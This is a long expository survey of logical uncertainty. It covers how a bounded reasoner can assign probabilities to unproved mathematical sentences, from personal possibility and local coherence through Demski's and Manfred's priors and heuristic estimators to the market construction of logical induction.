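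Personal possibility can be extended to sentences with quantifiers. Huang (2019), in *On Learning to Prove*, designs a program that searches for proofs in first-order logic, guided by probabilities over a finite list of mutually exclusive possibilities. The program can give logically equivalent statements different probabilities, because making them equal would require the theorem prover it is supposed to become. Huang calls an agent reasonable if it never gives zero probability to a possibility it has not been able to refute. By this standard, the agent that has not deduced C must give it a probability strictly between 0 and 1. But the list of possibilities grows extremely fast. With one relation and two nested quantifiers, it already has 2^512 entries, or about 10^154.

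### Why the easy steps cannot all be compulsory

One compromise is to excuse people for missing hard entailments but not easy ones. Elga and Rayo point out that anyone who understands "and" would be irrational to consider "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny". They say that probabilities *respect* an entailment if the entailed sentence is at least as probable as the sentence that entails it. A rule could then say that people's probabilities must respect every obvious entailment but need not respect any others.

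No such rule can work if each person has a single set of probabilities. Consider a proof that goes from S₁ to S₂, then to S₃, and so on to Sₙ, where each step is obvious. Respecting the steps means that

P(S₁) ≤ P(S₂) ≤ ... ≤ P(Sₙ),

so P(S₁) ≤ P(Sₙ), and the person also respects the entailment from the first line to the last, however hard it is to see. Skipper and Bjerring give a version of the argument for worlds. If a world contains the premises of a proof but not its conclusion, it must break off at some step, and every step is easy. A world that obeys all the easy steps therefore obeys all of logic.

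The same problem arises for the agent that doubts C. Let K be the conjunction of its three original premises, and let L be "B and (B implies C)". K entails L by one use of modus ponens and some regrouping, and L entails C by another. If the agent must respect both entailments, P(K) = 1 leads to P(L) = 1 and then to P(C) = 1. If it need not respect either, it can assign any probability to C, as Hacking allows.

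One might instead require people to respect an entailment only if they can derive it within a fixed number of steps. In Skipper and Bjerring's definition, a set of sentences *n-entails* a sentence if one can infer the sentence from the set by applying rules from a given list at most n times. For example, if modus ponens is the only rule, the premises A, "A implies B" and "B implies C" 1-entail B. They do not 1-entail C, because deriving C takes two steps, unless B is added as a premise.

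In an ordinary logic, entailment is transitive, meaning that whatever follows from the consequences of some premises also follows from the premises, but n-entailment lacks this property. The difference matters because the probability rules can be adapted to other logics, as Weatherson did for intuitionistic logic. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, credit Paris with showing that many logics have their own version of coherence. Using n-entailment in the rule that if X entails Y, then P(X) ≤ P(Y) does not produce such a version, because ≤ is transitive even when n-entailment is not. As long as each single step is an n-entailment, the inequalities link up into the same chains as under ordinary entailment.

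In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), the logician Haim Gaifman applies the probability rules to a restricted set of sentences instead of limiting the steps in a derivation. An entailment counts only if its derivation stays inside that set. Sentences outside the set have no probability, so a chain of inequalities cannot pass through them.

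This is stricter about C than Hacking's account. If the agent has probabilities for its premises, for B and for C, the whole derivation of C lies inside the set, so C must have probability 1. The agent can avoid this only by having no probability for C or for one of the sentences in the derivation. Gaifman's restriction helps more with long proofs. Someone adding 298 and 587 by counting in ones might have probabilities for the first and last of the 588 equations but for few of those between them, and could then doubt the result.

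The inequalities still hold along every chain inside the set, so the agent is omniscient about whatever it can prove there. It may also have to change its existing probabilities when the set grows because, like the robot with the prime, it cannot always keep them and assign probabilities to the new sentences without breaking the rules. The probability it can give a conclusion therefore depends on which other sentences it is considering.

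### Counting the steps an agent can take

Skipper and Bjerring conclude that no logical requirement on beliefs at a single moment can succeed. They model an agent's ability to reason by the belief states it could reach from its current one. Following a 1975 proposal by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, they include impossible worlds, which can be any sets of sentences that look possible to the agent, even incomplete or contradictory ones. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds that contain it.

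Suppose all the agent's worlds contain A, B and the two implications. Worlds with a total weight of 0.5 also contain C, and the rest contain neither C nor its negation, so the probability of C is 0.5. To take one step of reasoning, the agent replaces each world with an expansion, which keeps the old sentences and can add new ones that follow within one step. The worlds without C can gain it from B and "B implies C". Each expanded world keeps its old weight, so the probability of C rises to 1.

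If the agent had not yet inferred B, one step would make it certain of B and a second would make it certain of C. The same method works for uncertain premises. If "B implies C" were missing from worlds with a total weight of 0.2, and none of these contained C, the probability of C would rise to only 0.8.

The main results replace rules about what an agent believes with rules about what it can come to believe. If X n-entails Y and X has probability x, some reasoning of at most n steps gives Y a probability of at least x. If X is provable from no premises within n steps, some reasoning of at most n steps makes the agent certain of X. If X n-entails Y, the agent can also become certain of Y given X within n steps. The agent can therefore make easy inferences without having already followed every chain of them to its conclusion.

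But these results do not require the agent to do any reasoning. Doing nothing is always one way to spend n steps, so whatever is true after *every* n-step process was true at the start. The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that a theory of rationality should specify what people ought to infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that someone who drew every inference they could would fill their mind with trivialities, and that formal theories do not specify which evidence to gather either. This reply is reasonable, but an agent could still stay at 0.5 for C indefinitely, even with a dollar at stake, without violating anything in the model.

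The number n is also hard to interpret as a limit. After one inference the agent is in a new state, from which it can take another n steps, so n restricts the agent only if it limits the total number of steps for the whole task. Skipper and Bjerring state that if X and Y are each within n steps of a world, then "X and Y" is within n + 1. This is correct only if the agent can carry out separate inferences at the same time and count them as one step. Otherwise, if X and Y each take one separate use of modus ponens, joining them takes a third step, which is more than n + 1 = 2.

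### Probabilities that depend on what the agent is attending to

Elga and Rayo do make some steps compulsory, but they avoid the chain of inequalities by dropping the assumption that a person has only one set of probabilities. For example, two people may be looking for a six-letter crossword answer ending in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other has this information available for writing an essay but not for filling in the crossword.

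They represent such a person by an access table, which lists the situations in which the person might have to make a choice and gives a probability function for each. The person should maximise expected utility using the function for the present situation. Every function is coherent over possible worlds, but in some of those worlds people use words such as "and" differently. A function can therefore leave it open whether "it is sunny and windy" is true only if "it is sunny" is true.

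The compulsory part concerns the sentences that the person is attending to. In each situation, the person must be certain that "not", "and" and "or" work normally when applied directly to those sentences. Elga and Rayo prove that this is equivalent to a local form of coherence. If the person is attending to X and Y, then

- P(not X) = 1 − P(X),
- P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y), and
- P(X and Y) is no greater than P(X) or P(Y).

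These rules apply to more complicated sentences only when the person attends to their parts. The person then conditions every function in the table on the logical information just noticed, and a train of thought is a series of these updates.

To apply this to the agent and C, write "A implies B" as "not A, or B", and "B implies C" as "not B, or C". Suppose that the agent is certain of A and both implications throughout and already handles "not" correctly. The four combinations of truth values for B and C start with equal weight:

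| What the agent attends to | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the parts | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Not A" and B | 1 | 1/2 |
| Then "not B" and C | 1 | 1 |

The agent can assign C a probability of 0.5 after the first inference because it has not yet attended to "not B" and C together. Once it does, it must be certain of C. If it had taken the steps in the opposite order, the first step would have ruled out the case where B is true and C is false. Three combinations would have remained, giving B a probability of 1/3 and C a probability of 2/3. The second step would then have made both certain.

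The chain of inequalities does not arise here because no single function has to respect every obvious entailment. Elga and Rayo give the example of Gottlob Frege, who understood his logical system but had not noticed that it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him. Each obvious consequence of the system was available to Frege in some situation, but the decisive one was available only when he attended to the case in Russell's letter. Avoiding the chain depends on narrow attention, however, because an agent that attends to "not A", B, "not B" and C at once has to be certain of C immediately.

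Because attending to something is a choice, the theory also applies to deciding what to think about. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Professor Moriarty offers Dr Watson a bet for £5 that pays £100 if a long logical formula is true. The formula is a contradiction, but Watson cannot see this at a glance. He can accept, refuse or examine part of the formula first, and he should examine it if the expected gain is worth the effort. The theory therefore takes the effort of thinking into account, as Savage wanted. But deciding whether to think also takes thought, and Elga and Rayo accept that a person must at some point choose without further calculation.

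Local coherence can still demand too much. Dogramaci suggested an example in which someone drawing a card gives "ace" a probability of 4/52, "heart" 13/52 and "ace and heart" 1/52. As soon as this person attends to "ace" and "heart", the rules require a probability of 16/52 for "ace or heart". Many people would need a moment to work that out, and nobody would normally call them irrational. Elga and Rayo concede that a realistic account of what is obvious to ordinary people would be too messy for a short mathematical definition.

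### The local form of Cox's argument

Van Horn's requirements assume a full Boolean algebra. If A and B have plausibilities, so do "not A", "A and B", and A given B. Equivalent propositions always have the same plausibility. A bounded reasoner may lack some of these plausibilities and may not recognise some of the equivalences. Even so, much of Cox's derivation still works.

The derivation establishes facts about two functions on numbers, F for conjunction and S for negation. The proof that F is associative only requires the reasoner to recognise that "(A and B) and C" is equivalent to "A and (B and C)" in enough cases to cover a dense set of plausibilities. Tosses of three unrelated biased coins can supply these cases. A few other short equivalences about the same coins are enough for the sum rule. A reasoner that understands the coins but cannot prove any theorem of arithmetic therefore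 already has a scale on which F is multiplication and S(x) = 1 − x.

If the same F and S apply to every subject, the two rules also hold for arithmetic, wherever the reasoner has the plausibilities they connect. The only restriction is that the reasoner cannot replace one proposition with another until it has recognised that they are equivalent. Without the assumption of shared functions, which is familiar from the debate over Halpern's counterexample, F could be different for mathematical propositions, and nothing about them would follow from the coins.

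F may not exist in Skipper and Bjerring's model. One agent might have only worlds that contain B and C but not the sentence "B and C". This agent gives probability 1 to B and to C given B, but probability 0 to "B and C". Another agent, whose worlds also contain the conjunction, gives all three probability 1. No function of the first two probabilities can give the third for both agents.

Skipper and Bjerring therefore stop defining conditional probability by means of the conjunction. They define P(C | B) as the share of the weight of the worlds containing B that belongs to worlds containing both B and C. It follows that

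P(C | B) P(B) = P(B | C) P(C),

since both sides are the total weight of the worlds that contain both sentences. This is enough for Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability. The regrouping in Cox's proof also works for this total weight, because the worlds that contain three given sentences are the same worlds however one groups the sentences. The probability rules thus survive for sets of worlds, and the probability of the sentence "B and C" reaches the value they require once the agent takes the step of joining B and C.

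For the agent that is certain of B and of "B implies C", one can list exactly which equivalences force it to accept C. Suppose that it has all the relevant probabilities and follows both rules, and that it recognises that "B implies C" is equivalent to "not (not C and B)". By the sum rule, P(not C and B) = 0. The product rule gives

P(not C | B) P(B) = 0,

and since P(B) = 1, P(not C | B) = 0. The sum rule then gives P(C | B) = 1, so

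P(C and B) = P(C | B) P(B) = 1.

If the agent also recognises that "C and B" is equivalent to "B and C", then P(B | C) P(C) = 1, which is possible only if P(C) = 1.

To keep C at 0.5, the agent must have missed one of these two equivalences or have no value for one of the intermediate probabilities. Missing an equivalence would be strange, since an agent that can regroup statements about coins should also see that "C and B" is equivalent to "B and C". A missing probability is much more ordinary. An agent that has never considered how plausible C is given B violates neither rule by giving C a probability of 0.5. Once it does, the rules allow only one answer, but Cox's requirements don't determine when it must consider the question.

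## Probabilities for mathematical sentences, revised as proofs arrive

Hacking and those who followed him allow a reasoner a range of probabilities for an unproved statement. But Savage's bettor needs a single probability for the digit of π and a rule for revising it after each new deduction. Some methods start from coherent probabilities for every sentence and approximate them in stages. Others start from near-total ignorance and add constraints as the reasoner proves them, or revise an estimate using arguments that fall short of proof.

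### Distributions over complete theories

A complete theory in first-order logic is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. It corresponds to a row of a truth table in propositional logic. Suppose we spread a total weight of 1 over the complete theories and let P(A) be the weight of those that contain A. Equivalent sentences then have equal probability, because the same theories contain both. The sum rule holds because every complete theory contains exactly one of A and "not A".

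Haim Gaifman developed this approach for first-order logic in 1964. Hutter, Ng and colleagues extended it to higher-order logic, which can also quantify over properties and functions, in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). They proved that if the language has countably many symbols, every coherent function comes from exactly one distribution over models, so choosing coherent probabilities for mathematical sentences is the same as choosing such a distribution.

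Gaifman's condition restricts the choice of probabilities by requiring that the probabilities of ever longer conjunctions of instances tend to that of the universal statement. It therefore rules out giving any weight to models in which every named object has a property Q but some unnamed object lacks it.

This makes it possible to learn general statements from instances. Let U be "for all x, Q(x)", and let t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on be all the names in the language. U entails each of its instances, so the product rule gives

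P(U | Q(t₁), ..., Q(tₙ)) = P(U) / P(Q(t₁) and ... and Q(tₙ)).

If P(U) is positive and Gaifman's condition holds, the denominator falls towards P(U) and the ratio rises towards 1. For example, suppose that P(U) is 0.1 and that, if U is false, each instance independently has a probability of 1/2 of being true. After ten confirmed instances, the probability of U is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,024), or about 0.99.

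Hutter and colleagues also construct a prior that can learn in this way. They list all the sentences that are true in at least one model without unnamed exceptions. For the i-th sentence, they pick one such model and give it a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. Every sentence on the list has positive probability, and Gaifman's condition holds because none of the chosen models has unnamed exceptions.

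Gaifman's condition rules out the stronger requirement that every *consistent* sentence have positive probability. If the language has only one name, a, the sentence "a has the property Q but something else does not" is consistent. But the condition makes "something lacks Q" exactly as probable as "a lacks Q", so the sentence has probability 0.

The construction proves that such priors exist, but no one could carry it out, because no program can decide which sentences belong on the list. Like any coherent function that is certain of arithmetic, such a prior would also not help the robot with the prime.

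### Building a theory at random

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, describes a distribution over complete theories that a program can at least approach. Each theory grows one sentence at a time:

1. Draw a sentence from a random grammar that favours short sentences.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat without end.

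The probability of A is the probability that a run of this process eventually keeps A. To show that these probabilities are coherent, Demski checks Weatherson's four conditions for a probability function, using classical logic. A run never keeps a refutable sentence. A theorem conflicts with nothing, so the run keeps it as soon as it comes up, and every sentence comes up eventually. If A entails B and the run has kept A, any sentence that conflicts with B also conflicts with A. Nothing can then exclude B, so the run eventually keeps B too. A similar argument covers the condition on "and" and "or".

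No program can carry out the consistency test in the second step, so Demski replaces it with a time-limited search for contradictions. To estimate P(A), the program draws sentences until it has kept either A or "not A". After each draw, it spends time t looking for a contradiction and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. When the run ends, it records the result, increases t and starts a new run. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected ones become rarer as t grows, and the share of runs that end with A approaches P(A). The paper's code also mistakenly stops and counts A as kept when it has just dropped A. It should keep drawing, or the share for a refutable A would not fall to 0.

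The time limit lets the method express logical uncertainty. Suppose the robot starts from the axioms of arithmetic, and t is long enough to rule out even digits, 5, and the possibility that two different digits are both correct, but too short to calculate the prime. The four remaining answers, 1, 3, 7 and 9, have the same length and form, so each should get a probability of about 1/4. With a long enough search, the program would reject the three wrong ones.

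A universal statement U, "everything has Q", also has a positive probability, because a run may draw it early. Each confirmed instance raises that probability, but Demski concedes that it does not rise to 1. Some runs may begin with the sentence "everything except c has Q, and c is neither 0 nor the successor of anything". No number of confirmed instances can rule these runs out, because Q(0), Q(1), Q(2) and so on are all true in them even though U is false.

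Imposing Gaifman's condition would remove them, but it would create another problem. Will Sawin proved that if a program can approach an assignment of probabilities in the limit, and that assignment gives probability 1 to every true universal statement whose instances a program can check, then it gives probability 0 to some true statement of the form "for every x there is a y". The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it claims that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

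*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later version, by Demski and others, which draws random programs that print sentences, rather than drawing the sentences directly. One short program can print an infinite list of axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic. The hope was that this version would share the strengths of Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that gives more weight to patterns that short programs can generate. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that it does not, though the post calls its argument a proof sketch with a hole at the end.

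### Starting from 1/2

Manfred proposes a simpler method for the robot in *Logical uncertainty kind of a proposal at least*. The robot lists the sentences that matter to its problem and gives each a probability of 1/2. It then imposes only the constraints it has had time to prove and treats all remaining truth assignments as equally likely. This is Van Horn's counting rule, with the proved constraints as the premise.

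Once the robot proves that exactly one of the ten possible last digits of the prime is correct, it gives each a probability of 1/10. Further deductions raise the probabilities of 1, 3, 7 and 9 to 1/4 each, and finishing the calculation would raise the correct digit's probability to 1.

The rule works badly for universal statements. Suppose the robot has proved that k instances follow from U but has not proved any of the instances. If U is true, all k instances must be true, which leaves one truth assignment. If U is false, the instances can be true or false in any combination, which leaves 2^k assignments. Hence

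P(U) = 1/(2^k + 1).

Proving an instance removes the assignments in which it is false. After m of the k instances, the probability is 1/(2^(k−m) + 1):

| Instances known to follow from U | P(U) with no instance proved | P(U) with one proved | P(U) with all proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/513 | 1/2 |

Even proving every instance on the list only returns the robot's probability for U to its starting value of 1/2. That probability falls each time the robot notices that U implies an instance, and proving the instance only cancels the fall. Seeing that U implies Q(5) is usually much easier than proving Q(5), so a robot with more time may notice implications faster than it can prove instances. Its probability for U can then fall towards 0 even if every instance is provable.

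The robot does not learn to predict further instances either. After it has proved a thousand instances, three truth assignments remain for U and the next instance, because U cannot be true if that instance is false. The next instance is true in two of the three, so its probability is 2/3. The probability would be the same if the robot had proved no instances and were considering only that one.

In the comments under his post, Manfred defended the low figures, arguing that a universal statement can be false in many more ways than it can be true. He admitted that people expect simple patterns and are often right to. His robot cannot share this expectation because it treats each sentence as a letter with no internal structure. Demski's process does better with universal statements because it favours short sentences.

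### When nine statements in ten are true

That preference for short sentences causes a different failure, which Paul Christiano pointed out at a research workshop in 2013. In a note from the workshop, *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn (2013) supposes that exactly 90% of the statements Q(1), Q(2), ..., Q(10^100) are true and that nothing else is known about Q. If c is a number in this range, Q(c) should have a probability of about 0.9, but Demski's prior gives about 0.5 whenever c has a short description.

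A range of ten statements, exactly one of them false, shows why. Suppose a run of Demski's process has already kept this information. The first of the ten statements to come up is as likely to appear negated as not, so it has a probability of 1/2. If it is false, the other nine must be true. If it is true, the next statement again has an even chance. The second statement to come up therefore has a probability of 3/4, the third 7/8 and the fifth 31/32. The average over all ten is exactly 0.9, but the earliest statements are much more likely to be false than the later ones.

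In Hahn's example, the process in effect tosses fair coins for about the first 2 × 10^99 statements. About half of these come out false, which reaches the permitted number, so all the rest must be true. If the order were random, each statement would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But statements with short descriptions tend to come up first, and even a hundred-digit c can have a short description, such as "multiply π by a certain tower of sevens, round down and keep the last hundred digits".

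Simple numbers are sometimes exceptions to general patterns. For example, 2 is the only even prime. This might justify some extra doubt about Q(2), but not a probability of 0.5 for Q(n) when the short description of n has nothing to do with Q.

Manfred's rule handles this case correctly. Ten truth assignments make exactly one of the ten statements false, and any given statement is true in nine of them. However, the probabilities it assigns depend on which other sentences are on the robot's list. With no constraints, Q(1) has probability 1/2. If the robot adds U to the list and notes that U implies Q(1), that probability rises to 2/3, although the robot has learned nothing about the number 1.

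The workshop participants wanted a prior that a program could compute and quickly update, and that would converge as the reasoner considered more sentences. They also wanted it to assign a probability of at least 2^−L to every sentence of length L not already refuted, and to respect known frequencies. Hahn lists some incomplete ideas for meeting the last requirement. One is to condition on a different statement, that a sentence drawn at random, with a preference for short ones, has a 90% chance of being true. But the language then needs a way to express that preference.

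Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues later designed a method around an example they call the Benford test. The method identifies sequences of sentences whose truth values are indistinguishable from random and learns what fraction of the sentences are true. Logical induction, which sets probabilities through a market, also learns these frequencies.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often become confident in a conjecture without proving it or checking many instances. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study one way they do this. If we have estimates for P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, we provisionally set

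P(A and B) = P(A) P(B).

We revise this if someone notices a connection. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the principle in nearly this form in 2012.

A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent therefore gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, so the heuristic gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1.

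Noticing connections between x and x + 2 changes the estimate. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. But a prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is divisible by 3. The chance that x + 2 is not divisible by 3 is therefore 1/2 instead of 2/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The same reasoning for 5 multiplies it by 15/16, and larger primes have smaller and smaller effects. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

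The estimate can still be wrong by chance. Christiano and colleagues expect about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. A more serious risk is that someone will find a connection that overturns the argument. The same reasoning gives probability 1 to the claim that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Once we notice this, we must lower the probability from 1 to 0, which conditioning can never do.

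To make such reasoning precise, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess. To estimate the probability of a statement, one applies it to the statement's indicator, the 1-or-0 quantity that Dupré and Tipler also used. They want the estimator to have six properties:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
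- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and likewise for multiples.
- If someone can prove that a quantity is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps its estimate at or above 0.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- The order of the arguments, and any repetition of them, makes no difference.
- Without a reason to think two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of the estimates.

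They know of no estimator with all six properties. Simple estimators go wrong even on small logical circuits, which calculate an output of 0 or 1 from inputs of 0 or 1. In one example with three random inputs, the output is 1 if exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Treating every step as independent gives each intermediate value a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the output has an estimated probability of being 1 of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 2/8, because the two intermediate values share an input and usually agree. An estimator that tracks chosen correlations can correct such errors, but the one they tried often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

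A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which proofs to present can therefore mislead the estimator.

Christiano and colleagues argue that earlier methods for logical uncertainty, including those of Gaifman, Hutter and Demski, address a different problem, that of keeping probabilities coherent and learning from instances. A reasoner using those methods would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture after seeing the heuristic argument for it, though it might learn to trust such arguments after seeing many of them succeed.

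*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates of some kind were too low, it should already have raised them.

The success concerns neural networks with random weights. Each network multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers, called weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result, and repeats this over several layers. The weights determine the network's average output over random inputs, so uncertainty about that average is logical. The usual way to estimate it is to run the network on many sampled inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead approximate the distribution of values at each layer from the distribution at the previous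 layer. They use a method from the 2022 paper that tracks means, correlations and some higher-order relationships and drops the rest.

For networks with n values per layer, they prove that this reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling when n is large. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions. In tests on networks with four hidden layers and 256 values per layer, the method beat sampling across widely varying amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. These networks had random weights, which makes the relationships between their values unusually regular. A presumption of this kind can therefore give accurate estimates in one domain, but the result does not provide an estimator for mathematics in general.

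### Cox's requirements at a finite time

The prior of Hutter and colleagues meets Cox's requirements in full, even for equivalences that involve quantifiers, but it has no finite stages because no program computes it. The other methods can give an answer after limited work. R4 concerns which states of information exist, so it does not depend on how long the reasoner has worked. The remaining requirements lead to the sum rule, the product rule and equal probabilities for equivalent sentences, and the methods satisfy these at different times:

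| Method | Sum rule | Product rule | Equal probabilities for equivalent sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's approximation | At every time limit | For all sentences, only in the limit | For all sentences, only in the limit |
| Manfred's rule | At every stage | At every stage | Truth-table equivalences at every stage, others once proved |
| A heuristic estimator with the six properties | With any set of arguments | By definition | Once it has the proof |

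In Demski's approximation, each run ends with either A or "not A", so the shares of runs ending with each always add up to 1. But a run with too little time may keep A, B and "not (A and B)", which makes the conjunction less probable than the product rule requires. It may also keep one of two equivalent sentences and reject the other if the proof of their equivalence takes too long to find.

A heuristic estimator obeys the sum rule much as Dupré and Tipler's plausible values do, because its estimate of a sum equals the sum of its estimates. Christiano and colleagues do not define conditional probability. If we define P(A | B) as the estimate for "A and B" divided by the estimate for B, the product rule holds. But R1 can fail, because the estimates can fall outside the range 0 to 1 until the estimator receives an argument that they lie within it.

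Manfred's rule meets all of Cox's requirements, as Van Horn states them, at every stage, because it is an ordinary probability distribution over the rows of a truth table. Each new proof adds a constraint to X, and the robot conditions on it. This treats a proof like any other evidence, as Kurros proposed. The robot still has to count truth assignments, which can take longer than the ten seconds it has. The rule also performs poorly on universal statements, so a reasoner can satisfy Cox's requirements at every stage and still learn nothing about such a statement from a thousand proved instances.

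## Logical induction: beliefs that become coherent over time

Manfred's rule puts coherence at every stage ahead of learning from proved instances. Garrabrant and colleagues reverse these priorities. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a never-ending market for sentences, and they do not require the prices on any particular day to satisfy the sum rule or the product rule. They require only that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, and they call a reasoner that meets this requirement a logical inductor. They prove that the requirement guarantees coherence, but only for the values that the prices approach in the long run.

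### A market in sentences

The framework starts with a deductive process, a program that adds finitely many sentences to a list each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner trusts the list but needs opinions about sentences not yet on it.

Each day the reasoner gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75%. The reasoner has to buy or sell shares at its own prices.

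A trader is a rule that turns the history of prices, including today's, into orders to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader can profit from inconsistent prices without any information about what the sentences mean. For example, one trader compares the prices of A and "not not A" every day, buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. If they cost 50 and 54 cents, it earns 4 cents on each pair of shares, whether A is true or false.

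Garrabrant and colleagues calculate the total value of a trader's cash and shares on day n under every assignment of true and false that respects the truth tables and makes all the sentences on that day's list true. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

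Manfred and Kurros disagreed about which cases count as possible when judging a set of bets. In logical induction, a case counts as possible until the theorems listed so far rule it out by truth tables. This is close to Hacking's personal possibility, except that the bets must be valued using truth tables.

A trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of A and B true, so the shares are worth at least $10. This gain of at least $5 is a Dutch book against the reasoner, but the trader exploits the market only if it can keep repeating such gains without limit.

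### Buying theorems at 90 cents

Suppose a simple program writes out a new theorem every day, each easy to state but hard to prove. The market always prices the day's theorem at 90 cents. A trader that buys a share gains 10 cents when the proof arrives, because the share is then worth a dollar.

A trader who buys a share every day may still fail to exploit the market. Suppose that the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 2n. By day 100 the trader has spent $90 on 100 shares, and proofs have arrived for 50 of them. If the list does not rule out all of the other 50 being false, the trader's worst possible position is $50 − $90, a loss of $40. By day 1,000 it is a loss of $400. The worst-case loss grows without limit, even though every share will eventually pay.

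The trader can solve this by holding only one unproved share at a time. It buys a share, waits for the proof and then buys another. After k proofs and one further purchase, its worst possible position is

0.10k − 0.90 dollars.

The trader can therefore never be more than 90 cents down, and its gains grow without limit, though they may grow very slowly. If a sentence bought on day n is proved on day 2n, the trader buys on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and has completed only nine trades by day 1,000. It still exploits the market, because the definition of exploitation sets no deadline.

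A logical inductor therefore cannot price the day's theorem at 0.90 on infinitely many days. The same argument applies to 0.99, where each trade earns a cent. The price of the day's theorem can fall short of 1 by at least a given amount, however small, on only finitely many days, so these prices must approach 1.

In the full proof, a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch from buying nothing to buying a whole share. It can instead buy nothing at 95 cents or more, a full share at 90 cents or less, and a fraction in between. The trader must also work fast, but checking whether the list settles a sentence can be slow. It therefore runs each check for a limited number of steps and treats the share as unproved until a check succeeds. This delays its purchases but does not stop them.

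### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. One part of their algorithm finds prices at which a given trader cannot profit. Suppose a trader deals in a single sentence and orders 6 − 10p shares when the price is p dollars, where a negative order means selling. It buys below 60 cents and sells above, so the algorithm sets the price at 60 cents, where the trader orders nothing and cannot gain. If another trader orders one share at any price, the algorithm charges it a dollar, the most the share could be worth.

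With many sentences, the trader's order for each may depend on all the prices. The algorithm then relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, has a fixed point, meaning a point that it maps to itself. The map here adds the trader's order for each sentence to that sentence's price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the trader either orders nothing on a given sentence, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0, and it cannot gain in any of these cases. A program searches through lists of fractional prices until it finds one close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, which keeps the trader's total gain below a dollar.

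The amount a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the price. Let S be the sentence "the price of S today is below 50 cents". S is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. If a trader switched from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, the algorithm would have no price to choose. A continuous trader must neither buy nor sell at some price, so the algorithm can choose that one. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can reliably predict whether they will be above or below it.

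The other part of the algorithm merges all the efficient traders into one. No program can decide in general whether another program is efficient, so the algorithm pairs every program with every possible time limit and stops the program when the limit expires. The resulting list contains every efficient trader. Trader number k starts trading on day k, in copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm scales down any order that could take a copy over its budget, multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 1/2^(k+b), and adds up the results.

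The merged trader can lose at most $2, because the budgets multiplied by these weights add up to $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to exploit it too. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, so the merged trader would also exploit the market. But the algorithm chooses each day's prices so that the merged trader gains less than a dollar in total. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

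The program needs an enormous amount of computation. For each list of prices it tries, it has to check every combination of truth values for the sentences in the merged trader's orders, and m sentences have 2^m combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions.

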